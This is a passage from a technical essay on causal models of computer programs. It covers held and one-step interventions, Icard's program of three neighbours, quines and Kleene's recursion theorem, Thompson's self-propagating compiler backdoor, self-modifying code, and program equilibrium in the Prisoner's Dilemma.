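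We can also write one pass as a set of equations. Each position except the last gets the smaller of two numbers: the old item just to its right, and the largest old item up to and including its own position. The last position gets the largest item of all. (The formula printed in the paper has a small error, which puts 1 in both of the first two positions for the list 3, 1, 2.) If we require the old and new lists to be the same, every sorted list is a solution, including 4, 5, 6, which is unrelated to our input. Geiger and colleagues' final model avoids this by keeping the input as separate variables and setting the output to the sorted input.

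This model gives the right answer if we change the input. But a one-step intervention during the run can have a permanent effect, unlike in the loop that tends to 6. If we change the middle number to 9 after the first pass, the list becomes 2, 9, 3 and ends as 2, 3, 9. The model has no variable for the list after the first pass, so it can't represent this change.

The final model can also give the wrong result for a held intervention. Suppose we hold the first position at 5 after every pass. The list then goes from 3, 2, 1 to 5, 1, 3, then 5, 3, 5, then 5, 5, 5, because each pass moves a 5 to the right and we then put another in the first position. Setting the first output to 5 in the final model gives 5, 2, 3, because the other two outputs still come from the sorted input.

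## A four-line program whose variables are held fixed

A held intervention can have surprising effects even in a program with no loop. Icard gives an example based on a story about three neighbours. Bea and Cam would both like to help Alf if he were in trouble, but neither wants to go if the other is already going. On hearing that Alf is in trouble, each looks once to see whether the other is on the way and, if not, gets ready and goes.

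In Icard's program, A is 1 if Alf is in trouble, B if Bea goes to help, C if Cam goes, D if Bea intends to go, and E if Cam intends to go. All five variables start at 0.

```
1  if A = 1 and C = 0:  D := 1
2  if A = 1 and B = 0:  E := 1
3  B := D
4  C := E
```

In line 1, Bea looks for Cam and decides to go if Cam isn't going. In line 2, Cam does the same. Lines 3 and 4 turn their intentions into actions. We can compare holding A at 1 with holding both A and B at 1:

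| | B, C, D, E with A held at 1 | B, C, D, E with A and B held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| After line 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| After line 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| After line 3 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| After line 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

In the first case, both neighbours go. In the second, Cam sees Bea going in line 2 and stays at home.

This breaks composition, the principle that fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. When we hold only A at 1, B and C both end at 1. By composition, also holding B at 1 should leave C at 1, but C ends at 0 because line 2 now reads B as 1. When we held only A, B was still 0 when line 2 read it and became 1 later.

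Reversibility fails too. With A held at 1, holding B at 1 gives C = 0, and holding C at 0 gives B = 1. Since each of these values produces the other, reversibility implies that C is 0 when we hold only A at 1, but C is 1.

Composition also holds in the theories of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, where "if A were true, C would be true" means roughly that C is true in the situations most like ours in which A is true. If B and C are true in all of those situations, then those are also the situations most like ours in which A and B are both true, so C is true there too. Icard argues that we would naturally accept both "if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go" and "if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not go". Neither theory allows both, unless we add information about time.

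### Three ways to read the same lines

We get different answers if we read the program as a set of equations. An equation has to give D a value in every case, so we need to add what D is when the condition in line 1 fails. The simplest choice is 0, its starting value:

- D = 1 if A = 1 and C = 0, and D = 0 otherwise
- E = 1 if A = 1 and B = 0, and E = 0 otherwise
- B = D
- C = E

If we set A to 1, these reduce to B = 1 − C and C = 1 − B. There are two solutions, one in which only Bea goes and one in which only Cam goes. The program's actual result, with both going, isn't a solution.

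A third reading uses the one-step delay of Gladyshev and colleagues. At every tick, we recompute all the variables from their values at the previous tick. With A held at 1 and the others starting at 0, the run is:

| Tick | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From tick 4 the pattern repeats. Bea and Cam both set out, notice each other, turn back, and set out again. They start in the same state and follow the same rule, so they always do the same thing, and the run never reaches either solution of the equations.

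The readings agree once we also hold B at 1:

| Reading | A held at 1 | A and B held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the lines once | Both go | Only Bea goes |
| Solve the equations | Exactly one goes (two solutions) | Only Bea goes |
| Recompute at every tick | Both go, then neither, repeating every four ticks | Only Bea goes |

The order of the lines matters only for the first reading. If we move `B := D` to the second line, Bea has already left when Cam looks, so only Bea goes, which is one of the two solutions of the equations.

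Our choice of 0 for the "otherwise" cases also matters. In the original program, D keeps its old value if the condition in line 1 fails. If we ran the four lines repeatedly with A held at 1, D and E would therefore stay at 1, and both neighbours would keep going. If a variable may appear in its own equation, we can express this by letting D equal itself when the condition fails, and similarly for E. The equations then have a third solution, in which both go.

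### A circle of influence without a loop

Icard defines direct influence using held interventions. X directly influences Y if we can hold every variable except Y fixed, change only the value at which we hold X, and get a different final value of Y. In Alf's program, B directly influences E. If we hold A at 1 and C and D at 0, then holding B at 1 instead of 0 changes the final value of E from 1 to 0.

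Checking every pair gives six arrows. A influences D and E, and the other four arrows form a circle:

B → E → C → D → B

The program runs each line only once, so nothing in a run goes round this circle. We can see where it comes from by unrolling the model. Let B₀ and C₀ be the starting values and B₁ and C₁ the final ones. Then D depends on A and C₀, E depends on A and B₀, B₁ is D, and C₁ is E. Apart from the arrows from A, the diagram consists of two separate chains:

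- C₀ → D → B₁
- B₀ → E → C₁

Holding B fixed means setting both B₀ and B₁. If we use one variable for both, and likewise for C, the end of each chain becomes the beginning of the other.

### Which diagrams programs can have

To define held interventions for all programs, Icard uses Turing machines whose tape stores the values of infinitely many variables. The intervention is a procedure for rewriting the machine's code:

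1. Add instructions at the beginning that give the held variables their chosen values.
2. Before every instruction, add a check of whether the head is on a cell that belongs to a held variable. If it isn't, carry out the instruction as usual. If it is, carry out the same instruction but leave the cell's contents unchanged.

When an instruction would write to a held variable, the new machine skips the write but carries out the rest of the instruction, so the head moves and the machine changes state as if the write had succeeded. This takes only a finite change to the code, even if the run never ends.

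If X influences Y, we can eventually confirm it by trying more and more pairs of interventions, running them side by side so that an endless run doesn't block the others. But Icard proves that no algorithm can always detect when X doesn't influence Y. For any machine M, we can write a program that runs M on the number in X₁ and stores the result in X₂. Then X₁ influences X₂ if and only if M can give two different outputs, and no algorithm can determine this for every M.

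The arrows of any program's influence diagram are therefore computably enumerable. An algorithm can list them one by one, but it may be unable to confirm that an arrow is missing. Icard also proves the converse, that every computably enumerable diagram belongs to some program. The program in the proof looks for the first two variables that aren't 0. Suppose these are X₂ and X₅. If X₂ is greater than 1, the program goes through the list of arrows until it finds X₂ → X₅, then copies X₂ into X₅ and stops. If X₂ is 1, it looks for X₅ → X₂ and copies in the other direction. If the arrow isn't on the list, the program never stops, so there is no final value to compare.

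The program as described has some extra arrows. Suppose the list contains X₁ → X₂ and X₂ → X₃ but not X₁ → X₃. We start X₃ at 1, hold X₂ at 2, and hold everything else except X₁ at 0. If X₁ is 0, the program copies the 2 into X₃. If X₁ is 2, the first two nonzero variables are X₁ and X₂, so the program stops without changing X₃. So X₁ does influence X₃. We can repair the proof by storing the choice of arrow in several variables and making the program run forever if they disagree. Changing a single variable then can't switch the program to a different arrow.

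So we can infer very little about the shape of a system's influence diagram from knowing that the system is a program, since the diagram can contain cycles and endless chains.

### What remains of the logic

If composition and reversibility both fail, which principles about "what if" questions are true of every program? Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, give a complete list. They interpret [X ← 1](Y = 0) as "if we hold X at 1, every run that halts ends with Y = 0". If no run halts, the statement is trivially true, just as it is for equations with no solution. Apart from ordinary propositional logic, they need only three principles:

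- Held variables end with the values at which we hold them.
- If an intervention leads to β, and β logically implies γ, then the intervention leads to γ.
- If an intervention leads to "β implies γ" and also to β, then it leads to γ.

Deterministic programs satisfy one more principle: if some halting run ends with β, then every halting run does. Programs that always halt satisfy another: if every halting run ends with β, then at least one does.

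Each of these principles is about a single intervention. So if we know what a program does when we hold A fixed, we can't infer anything about what it does when we hold both A and B fixed. Composition would have linked the two.

To prove that the list is complete, Ibeling and Icard show how to write a program for any consistent set of answers. The program works like a lookup table. It first determines which variables are being held, then produces whatever result the table gives for that intervention. To find out whether X is being held, it tries to change X. In simplified form, the test is:

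```
saved := X
X := 1 - X
if X = saved then Y := 1 else Y := 0
X := saved
```

In an ordinary run, the second line changes X, so Y ends at 0, and the last line restores X. If we hold X fixed, the second line has no effect, so Y ends at 1. This happens even if we hold X at 0, the value it would have started and ended with anyway. Unrolling the model makes the result less mysterious, because it shows that X would otherwise have briefly been 1 after the second line.

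The lookup tables don't need unlimited memory, and the same principles are complete for programs that use only a limited number of variables. Composition therefore fails even for very simple machines. Ibeling and Icard mention that Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors had already found similar failures in 1991 in neural networks with some units "clamped" to fixed values.

Two related problems differ greatly in difficulty. The first is deciding whether *any* program satisfies a given statement about interventions. Ibeling and Icard prove that this is NP-complete, meaning that we can check a proposed solution quickly and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. Deciding whether a formula of ordinary propositional logic can be true is also NP-complete. The proof uses the lookup tables again. If any program satisfies the statement, so does a reasonably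 short lookup table, and we can read its answers directly from its code. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) shows that the problem is still NP-complete when the statements compare probabilities.

The second problem is to decide whether a *particular* program satisfies the statement. No algorithm can do this in general, because even finding out whether a program halts with Y = 1 when we hold X at 1 may require solving the halting problem. We can't assume that somebody else's program is a lookup table, so we may have no better method than running it and waiting.

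Computability adds a restriction only when there are infinitely many statements. For example, take a function f that no program can compute, with f(n) never equal to n. Suppose we require that, for every n, holding Xₙ at 1 makes the variable numbered f(n) equal to 1 and leaves all the others at 0. A lookup table can satisfy any finite number of these requirements. But no program can satisfy them all, because we could then compute f(n) by holding Xₙ at 1 and seeing which other variable became 1.

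### Should every variable have a time?

We can block the counterexample to composition by giving each variable a time, as Halpern does when unrolling cyclic equations. In Alf's case, this splits the question "what if Bea were going?" in two. With A set to 1:

- If Bea is already going when Cam looks, so that B₀ = 1, then Cam stays at home.
- If Bea goes at the end, so that B₁ = 1, then Cam goes too, as in the ordinary run.

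Composition holds for these variables. Without intervention, B₀ = 0 and B₁ = 1, and fixing either or both at these values changes nothing.

Ibeling and Icard accept that the example depends on an ambiguity about when Bea is going, and that adding times removes the ambiguity. But they consider it "excessively stringent" to require times everywhere. Many standard causal models don't have them, and neither do the English sentences about Bea and Cam. They add that we may have to reason about a system whose inner workings we don't understand. For instance, an image generator might produce pictures with blue sky and clouds when we ask for a cityscape, but no clouds when we ask for a cityscape with a blue sky.

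The image example is weaker than it looks, because "the request mentions a blue sky" and "the picture has a blue sky" are different variables. We can distinguish them without knowing how the generator works, and changing the request is not the same as setting the sky's color in the picture. Holding the sky's pixels at blue while the generator fills in the rest would match Alf's program more closely.

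When we have a program's source code, times are easy to include because unrolling provides them automatically. They also allow one-step interventions. The argument for leaving them out is stronger for everyday language, which is Icard's main interest. Icard suggests that people may judge "what if" sentences by running a simulation in their heads, in which case a theory of these judgments should allow for the ways simulations differ from equations. Icard doesn't claim that programs capture causality better than equations do, and thinks that equations may often be more useful for scientific explanation.

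Peters and Halpern's outcome lists also let us avoid times. Such a list records that holding A at 1 leads to both neighbours going, and that holding A and B at 1 leads to only Bea going. But it doesn't show why Cam's decision changes, whereas the unrolled model shows that the decision depends on B₀.

### When programs and equations agree

The disagreement disappears for the programs covered by Ibeling and Icard's 2019 theorem, mentioned earlier. These programs have infinitely many variables, all blank at the start, and may run forever as they fill them in. The theorem's four conditions, in brief, are:

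1. The program writes each variable at most once.
2. Every variable gets a value under every computable intervention.
3. A computable time map gives every variable a natural number, and whenever X influences Y, X has the smaller number.
4. Holding variables at their usual values changes nothing.

Each such program has an equivalent system of computable equations, and each such system has an equivalent program. Each equation may depend only on variables with smaller numbers in the time map. The numbers need only follow the order of influence, which can differ from the order in which the program writes the variables. This makes the time map a natural candidate for logical time.

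To turn equations into a program, Ibeling and Icard use a strategy much like the recursive factorial function. The program goes through the variables one at a time. If it needs the value of X and X is still blank, it starts to compute the equation for X. Whenever that computation needs another variable, Y, there are three possibilities:

- If Y already has a value, the program uses it.
- If Y is blank and has a smaller number than X, the program pauses and computes Y first.
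- If Y is blank and doesn't have a smaller number, the program uses an arbitrary value, because the equation for X can't depend on Y.

Each self-call moves to a smaller number, so the chain of calls must end.

To turn a program into equations, we compute each variable X as a function of the others by holding the others at given values, running the program, and waiting until it writes X. If holding variables at their usual values changes nothing, then the program's usual result satisfies all of these equations. We need the time map to show the converse, that the solution of the equations is the program's result after every intervention. The time map ensures that holding later variables can't affect earlier ones.

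The same method applied to Alf's program gives the four simultaneous equations from earlier. For example, if we hold every variable except D fixed, D ends at 1 exactly when A = 1 and C = 0. But the result with both neighbours going doesn't satisfy these equations, so the equations don't match the program.

Alf's program would violate the last two conditions even if it didn't overwrite the starting values of B and C. A version that treats blank variables as 0 and writes each variable only once would give the same answers when we hold A, or A and B. But it would have no time map, because the numbers would have to increase from B to E, from E to C, from C to D, and from D back to B. Holding B at 1, its usual final value when A is 1, would also still change C. The unrolled version, with separate variables B₀ and B₁, satisfies all four conditions.

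For programs that meet the conditions, composition and reversibility are valid again, and so is a principle that forbids circles of influence. Deciding whether any model satisfies a given statement is still NP-complete. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) extends the equivalence to programs that toss coins. Once the results of all the tosses are fixed, the program is deterministic and the earlier proof applies, so the program and the equations also give the same probabilities.

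The time map also excludes the endless chain in which X₁ copies X₂, X₂ copies X₃, and so on, although each finite part of the chain holds in some program in the class.

The fourth condition might seem to follow from the other three, but it doesn't. The toggle test isn't available to a program that can write each variable only once, but there is an even simpler test. An ordinary variable is blank until the program writes it, while a held variable has its value from the start. So the program can look at X before writing it:

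```
if X is blank then Y := 0 else Y := 1
if X is blank then X := 0
```

If the program then sets every other variable to 0, it satisfies the first three conditions. In an ordinary run, X and Y are both 0. If we hold X at either 0 or 1, Y is 1. Influence is defined by comparing two held values, so X doesn't influence Y. Y depends only on *whether* we hold X. No system of equations of this kind can match the program, because replacing the equation for X with X = 0 can't change Y if X was already 0.

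This can't happen if the program reads a variable only after writing it. Holding the variable at its usual value then blocks a write that would have made no difference, and every later step reads the same value as before.

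## A program that prints its own source code

A program can store text, and that text can be program code, including the program's own. A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. This one, in the programming language Python, appears in research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023):

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The semicolon separates two instructions. The first stores the 16 characters between the quotes under the name s. The second computes `s%s` and prints the result. In Python, a percent sign after a string means "use the string on the left as a template and fill it in with what is on the right". Here both are s, and Python fills in the template piece by piece:

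| Piece of the template | What Python puts there |
|---|---|
| `s=` | `s=` |
| `%r` (insert the string on the right, in quotes) | `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` |
| `;print(s` | `;print(s` |
| `%%` (insert one percent sign) | `%` |
| `s)` | `s)` |

The entries in the right-hand column join to form the whole program. Python doesn't process percent signs in the text it inserts, so the quoted copy keeps all of them.

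The quine reproduces its source code by using the string s twice, once as instructions for building the output and once as text to insert. A program that just printed one quoted string couldn't print its own source code, because the string would have to be as long as the program that contains it.

### Any program can use its own source

The quine computes its own source before printing it, so it could do something else with it instead. This version prints 41, the number of characters it contains:

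```
s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))
```

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this always works. Let f be any program with two inputs, a piece of source code and an ordinary input x. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that there is a program e, with one input, such that for every x

e(x) = f(e, x).

On the right, e stands for the program's source code. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) calls f a "blueprint" for what the program should do with its own code. If f returns its first input, e is a quine. If f counts the characters in its first input, e is a program like the one that prints 41.

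To prove the theorem, we need one tool. For a two-input program p and a text q, let fill(p, q) be the source of a one-input program that runs p with q as its first input. Writing this program is mechanical, since we only have to add q to p as a quoted string. Now let d be the two-input program

d(p, x) = f(fill(p, p), x)

and let e be fill(d, d). Then

e(x) = d(d, x) = f(fill(d, d), x) = f(e, x).

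The three steps use the definitions of fill, d and e, in that order. Like `s%s` in the quine, fill(d, d) inserts a template's text into the template itself. A programmer can therefore write f with a placeholder for "my source code" and leave the rest to an automatic procedure.

*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) uses a version of the theorem for several programs to let two servers check each other's code before they exchange confidential data. Each server's hardware computes a short fingerprint of the code it has loaded, and the other server compares this with the expected fingerprint. But if we write server B's fingerprint into server A's code, A's fingerprint changes. We then have to update B's code, which changes B's fingerprint, and so on forever. Imamura gives both programs the same stored templates, plus a line that identifies which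 program is which. Each server can then rebuild the other's exact source and compute its fingerprint while running.

The theorem has a second form, which Higuchi (2025) proves directly in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*. For any computable function f that turns each program into another, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). This follows from the first form if we let e compute f(e) from its own source and then run the result. The texts of e and f(e) can differ. For example, if we number all programs and let f add 1, there is still a number e for which programs e and e + 1 do the same thing on every input, even though e never equals e + 1.

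### The causal model of a run

Let P be the quine's source file and K the interpreter, the software that carries out Python instructions. Both come from outside the model. The other variables are:

- s, the string that K finds between the quotes in P
- I, the instruction that K finds after the semicolon that follows them
- O, the text that K prints when it carries out I using s

P influences s and I, which both influence O, and K influences s, I and O. There is no cycle, because nothing in the run influences P. The output is the same text as P, but none of the equations requires this. If the second instruction were `print("hello")`, we could use the same variables and only the values would differ. The self-reference is in what the string describes, which a diagram of influences doesn't show.

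A quine is a program P that satisfies P = run(P), where run(P) is the output of P. P appears on both sides of the equation, but the programmer solves it before the program runs, by finding a suitable P. Running P then computes run(P) once.

### Is the description still true?

We can intervene on the source, the stored string, the output or the interpreter. In Python, anything after `#` is a comment, which the interpreter ignores, so adding ` # hi` is a harmless way to change the text:

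| What we change | What the program prints | Same as the source file? |
|---|---|---|
| Source: add ` # hi` at the very end | The original quine | No |
| Source: add ` # hi` at the end of the quoted string | The quine with ` # hi` in both places | No |
| Source: add ` # hi` in both places | The quine with ` # hi` in both places | Yes |
| Stored string: add ` # hi` to s after the first instruction | The quine with ` # hi` in both places | No |
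| Output: replace it with "hello" | hello | No |
| Interpreter: make `%r` use double quotes | The original quine with double quotes | No |
| Interpreter: run at half the speed | The original quine | Yes |

If we edit the source before the run, the description stays true only if we edit the template to match. So when someone asks "what if line 3 had been different?" about a program that stores a copy of line 3, we have to choose whether to change the copy too.

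Changing s during the run removes P's influence on s, so the output no longer describes the file. Overwriting the output also makes the printed description false, but s is unchanged, so if the program ran `print(s%s)` again, it would print its source correctly.

Changing the interpreter can have either result. With double quotes, the output differs from the source file but is itself a quine for the new interpreter. If we leave K out of the model, these changes are rule changes. An interpreter could also delete a file whenever it prints. The output would still match the source character for character, but nobody could tell from the output that a file had been deleted.

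The quine never compares O with P, so it can't detect a mismatch between them. Imamura's servers can detect some mismatches, because the hardware computes a fingerprint from the code it loaded. If someone adds a comment outside the templates, the hardware's fingerprint differs from the one the server computes from its rebuilt source.

In *Computational reflection*, Maes calls a system reflective only if its description of itself is "causally connected" to it, so that a change to either changes the other. The quine fails this test in both directions. A program that opens its own source file and prints it would meet half the condition, because its output would include any comment we added to the file before running it, but changing the output wouldn't change the file.

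Maes illustrates causal connection with a robot arm and a stored record of its position. If someone pushes the arm, the record changes, and if the program changes the record, the arm moves. These are again the simultaneous equations X = Y and Y = X, so we need the unrolled model to find where the arm ends up.

We can also run the quine's output as a program, then run that program's output, and so on. Each program influences the next, and the quine is a fixed point of this process. If we add a comment at the very end of the source, it disappears after one generation. But if we intervene once on the template, adding the comment only inside the quotes, the edited program isn't a quine but prints one, and all later generations have the comment both inside and outside the quotes.

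### A compiler that passes on a change

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, used this kind of inheritance in a famous security example. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, he points out that a self-reproducing program can carry any amount of "excess baggage" and reproduce that too.

The example concerns a compiler for the language C. The compiler is itself written in C, so its developers use the existing compiled program, or binary, to compile the next version. If Sₙ is the source code of version n and Bₙ is its binary, then

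Bₙ = the result of running Bₙ₋₁ on Sₙ.

Each compiler binary depends on its source code and on the previous binary, so information can pass from one binary to the next even if it isn't in the source. Thompson first gives a harmless example, the C notation `\v`, which stands for the vertical tab, character number 11. The first compiler to support `\v` must have the number 11 in its source. After that, the source can define `\v` as `'\v'`, because the old binary already translates this to 11. Every later binary still contains the number, although it is no longer in the source.

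Thompson then altered the compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, the compiled program also accepted a password that Thompson knew. A second alteration used the same technique as a quine to make the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then restore the compiler's original source code.

Suppose S₁ contains the alterations and all later sources are clean. B₁ is altered, so it compiles the clean S₂ into an altered B₂. B₂ then compiles S₃ into an altered B₃, and so on, however long the source stays clean. Replacing one binary with a clean one removes the alterations from all later binaries, because each is then compiled from clean source by a clean compiler. Inspecting the later sources doesn't reveal the alterations, because they are only in the binaries.

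According to research!rsc, Thompson had written the code by June 1975, and another Unix group copied the altered compiler. The group noticed something was wrong because the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. A bug added one byte to a stored string each time. The group eventually ended up with a clean compiler, though by Thompson's account they never found out what had been in the old one. When research!rsc ran a version without the bug in 2023, the altered compiler was 12,918 bytes and the clean one 10,724. Compiling the clean source with the altered binary produced a 12,918-byte compiler again.

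### Programs that rewrite their own instructions

In the compiler example, each program writes the next one. A program can also change its own instructions while it is running. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) defines a self-modifying instruction as one that writes a value to a memory location that holds code. Take this program, with x starting at 3:

```
1  x := x + 1
2  replace the last number in line 1 with the value of x
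3  if x < 12, go to line 1
```

After the first pass, x is 4 and line 1 has become `x := x + 4`. After the second, x is 8 and line 1 is `x := x + 8`. The third pass sets x to 16, and the program stops.

Here, unlike in the quine, the data influences the instructions. The value of x determines what line 1 becomes, and line 1 determines the next value of x. To unroll this circle, we treat the instruction as a variable too. Let cᵢ be the content of line 1 when pass i begins, and xᵢ the value of x after that pass:

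- c₁ is `x := x + 1`, and cᵢ₊₁ is `x := x + ` followed by the value of xᵢ
- x₀ = 3, and xᵢ is the result of carrying out cᵢ on xᵢ₋₁

Influence now runs from c₁ to x₁, to c₂, to x₂ and so on, without a circle. We can intervene on an instruction in the same way as on a number:

| Intervention on line 1 | x after each pass |
|---|---|
| None | 4, 8, 16 |
| One-step: change it back to `x := x + 1` before the second pass | 4, 5, 10, 20 |
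| Held: keep it at `x := x + 1` | 4, 5, 6, … , 12 |

This approach also applies beyond toy programs. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) mentions a formal method that treats program code as an ordinary data structure. The abstract of *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* reports a procedure for rewriting self-modifying programs so that they don't modify themselves. In our example, we can store the changing number as k, which starts at 1. Line 1 then becomes `x := x + k`, and line 2 becomes `k := x`. Setting k to 1 before the second pass has the same effect as changing the instruction back.

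The motivation for that work was malicious software that hides its real code by rewriting itself. The question in the abstract is whether the meaning of such a program lies in the disguised code or the hidden code. We don't have to choose in the unrolled model, because it has separate variables for the code at different steps.

*On Self-Modifying Programs* (Reiter, 1972) describes another way to remove self-modification. We draw the program as a flowchart, with one box per instruction, and keep track of what every modifiable instruction currently contains. If a run can reach the same box when the modifiable instructions have different contents, we make a separate copy of the box for each case. Every box in the new flowchart then has a fixed meaning. This procedure ends if the instructions can have only finitely many contents.

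Reiter also gives an example where it fails because the program can keep adding instructions. The program repeats a test, adds another copy of instruction A each time the test succeeds, and carries out all the copies once it fails. An ordinary flowchart with finitely many boxes and no counter can't record how many copies to carry out. Our unrolled model can represent such a program if we give it infinitely many variables for instructions, as we did for the cells of a Turing machine's tape.

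### A program that does the opposite of a prediction

Kleene's theorem lets a program pass its own source to any other program. Suppose somebody claims to have a predictor H. We give H the source of a program, and it always halts and returns 0 or 1. If the program outputs 0 or 1, H is supposed to return that same number. We can then write:

```
p := H(my source code)
output 1 - p
```

This program outputs 1 if H returns 0, and 0 if H returns 1. H is wrong either way, so no predictor can always halt and always be right.

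Running the program produces no contradiction. Its source determines the prediction p, and p determines the output o = 1 − p, so the model is acyclic and has exactly one solution. A contradiction appears only if we also require the prediction to be correct, which adds the equation p = o. The two equations are then the same system as X = Y and Y = 1 − X, which has no solution when the values must be 0 or 1, so the predictor we asked for can't exist.

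A real predictor must therefore be wrong about this program or fail to answer. If H runs the program to predict it, the program runs H again, which runs the program again, and neither ever returns. As with the factorial function without its base case, the value "undefined" solves the equations and matches this run.

If H always returns 0 or 1, a second predictor can still predict the program's output correctly by running H on the program's source and subtracting the answer from 1. But we can write another program that outputs the opposite of what the second predictor returns.

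The same reasoning proves that no program can solve the halting problem. If a program could always determine whether another program halts, we could write a second program that runs this test on its own source, then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "doesn't halt".

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, and Higuchi explains it with a table. Suppose the rows are lists of zeros and ones, and we number the rows and columns in the same way:

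| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 0. Flipping each entry gives 1, 0, 1, which differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1, and from row 2 in column 2. If we add this list as a new row, with a matching column, it still can't be the flipped diagonal of the larger table, because its entry t in the new column would have to satisfy t = 1 − t, and neither 0 nor 1 does.

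None of this limits what a program can compute about its own text. The program that prints 41 reports its own length correctly, and a program can always check whether its source contains a particular character. The difficulty arises with questions about what the program will do.

Kleene's theorem still applies to those questions. Let f(e, x) run program e on x and return 1 minus the result. The theorem guarantees a program e with e(x) = 1 − e(x) for every x. Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation, so if those are the only possible outputs, e never returns anything.

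## Programs that run or reason about copies of themselves and each other

The predictor in the last example never returned because the program it was running also ran the predictor. A program can get stuck in the same way without a predictor. This one obtains its own source, as Kleene's theorem allows, runs it, and returns the result:

```
r := run(my source code)
output r
```

The first run starts a second, the second starts a third, and none of them returns. If we use a separate variable for each run's result, we get r₀ = r₁, r₁ = r₂ and so on. This is the same endless chain as in Peters and Halpern, and it has one solution for every possible value.

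We could instead use a single variable x for "what this program returns". The equation is then x = x, which is true of every value. If we change the last line of the program, the equation changes but the run still never ends:

| Last line | Equation | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| `output r` | x = x | every value |
| `output r + 1` | x = x + 1 | none |
| `output 10 - r` | x = 10 − x | 5 |
| `output 5` | x = 5 | 5 |

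All four programs never get past their first line, so we can't tell from the number of solutions whether a program returns. A lazy evaluator, however, would skip the first line of the last program and return 5. A program can safely run itself if something changes from one copy to the next, like the number that the factorial function passes down.

### Two programs that copy each other

Two programs can also run each other. The standard setting for this is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist interviewed in AXRP's *49* (2026), describes a version in which two players each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other player $3. Giving counts as cooperating and taking as defecting:

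| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | $3 each | First $0, second $4 |
| First defects | First $4, second $0 | $1 each |

Each player earns $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) has players submit programs that choose for them, and lets each program read the other's text. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns $3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most $1.

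This program reads its opponent's text without running it, so the causal model has no cycle. The two texts come from outside the model, and each output depends on both texts but not on the other output. If a fault changes the first program's output to "defect" after that program has finished, the second program still cooperates, whereas changing the first program's text can change both outputs. Tennenholtz also uses a programming language without loops, so every program halts.

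The same trick supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs that independent, possibly random, choices can produce, provided each player gets at least the amount the others could limit them to as punishment. In the game above, that minimum is $1. For example, one program could cooperate 60% of the time while the other always cooperates, which gives their players $3.40 and $1.80 on average. The second player accepts this because the first program would always defect if the second player submitted any other program.

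However, two programmers who write this program independently will probably not produce identical text. An extra space is enough to make both programs defect. Oesterheld gives the example of one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate".

A program would be more robust if it responded to what the other program does rather than to how it is written. Suppose each program cooperates exactly when the other does. If A and B are 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, the equations are A = B and B = A, which have two solutions, (0, 0) and (1, 1). If each program runs the other to find out what it does, they run each other forever. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) mention an earlier proposal to look for fixed points of such strategies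 directly, but object that there are often several fixed points or none, so the proposal doesn't give an algorithm.

### Stopping after a fixed number of simulations

The simplest way to end the regress is to limit its depth:

```
A(0) = cooperate
A(n) = B(n - 1)    for any larger n
```

B has the same two lines with the names swapped. If both programs start with n = 10, A(10) runs B(9), which runs A(8), and so on down to A(0). That call returns "cooperate", and every call above it returns the same answer. The model is now well-founded, so it has exactly one solution, which is determined by the default answer at n = 0. If both defaults were "defect", both programs would defect. If A's default were "cooperate" and B's were "defect", A would cooperate for even starting values of n and defect for odd ones.

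The limit also lets the second player cheat. Suppose B defects when n is 10 but cooperates for every smaller n. A(10) runs B(9), which cooperates, so A cooperates too. The real B, which starts with n = 10, then defects and earns $4. B can do this because the counter shows whether B is the real program or a simulation.

### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaces the counter with a random choice. With some small probability e, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result:

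```
with probability e: cooperate
otherwise: do what the other program does against me
```

If both players submit this program with e = 0.05, each program in the chain has a 5% chance of being the last. A chain contains 20 programs on average, counting the real one at the top. About 36% of chains are longer than 20 programs, and about 0.6% are longer than 100. The last program cooperates and the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

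Every program in the chain has to make its own random choice. If they all shared one choice, the chain would stop immediately with probability 5% and otherwise never stop.

We can also describe the pair by the probabilities a and b that each program cooperates:

- a = 0.05 + 0.95b
- b = 0.05 + 0.95a

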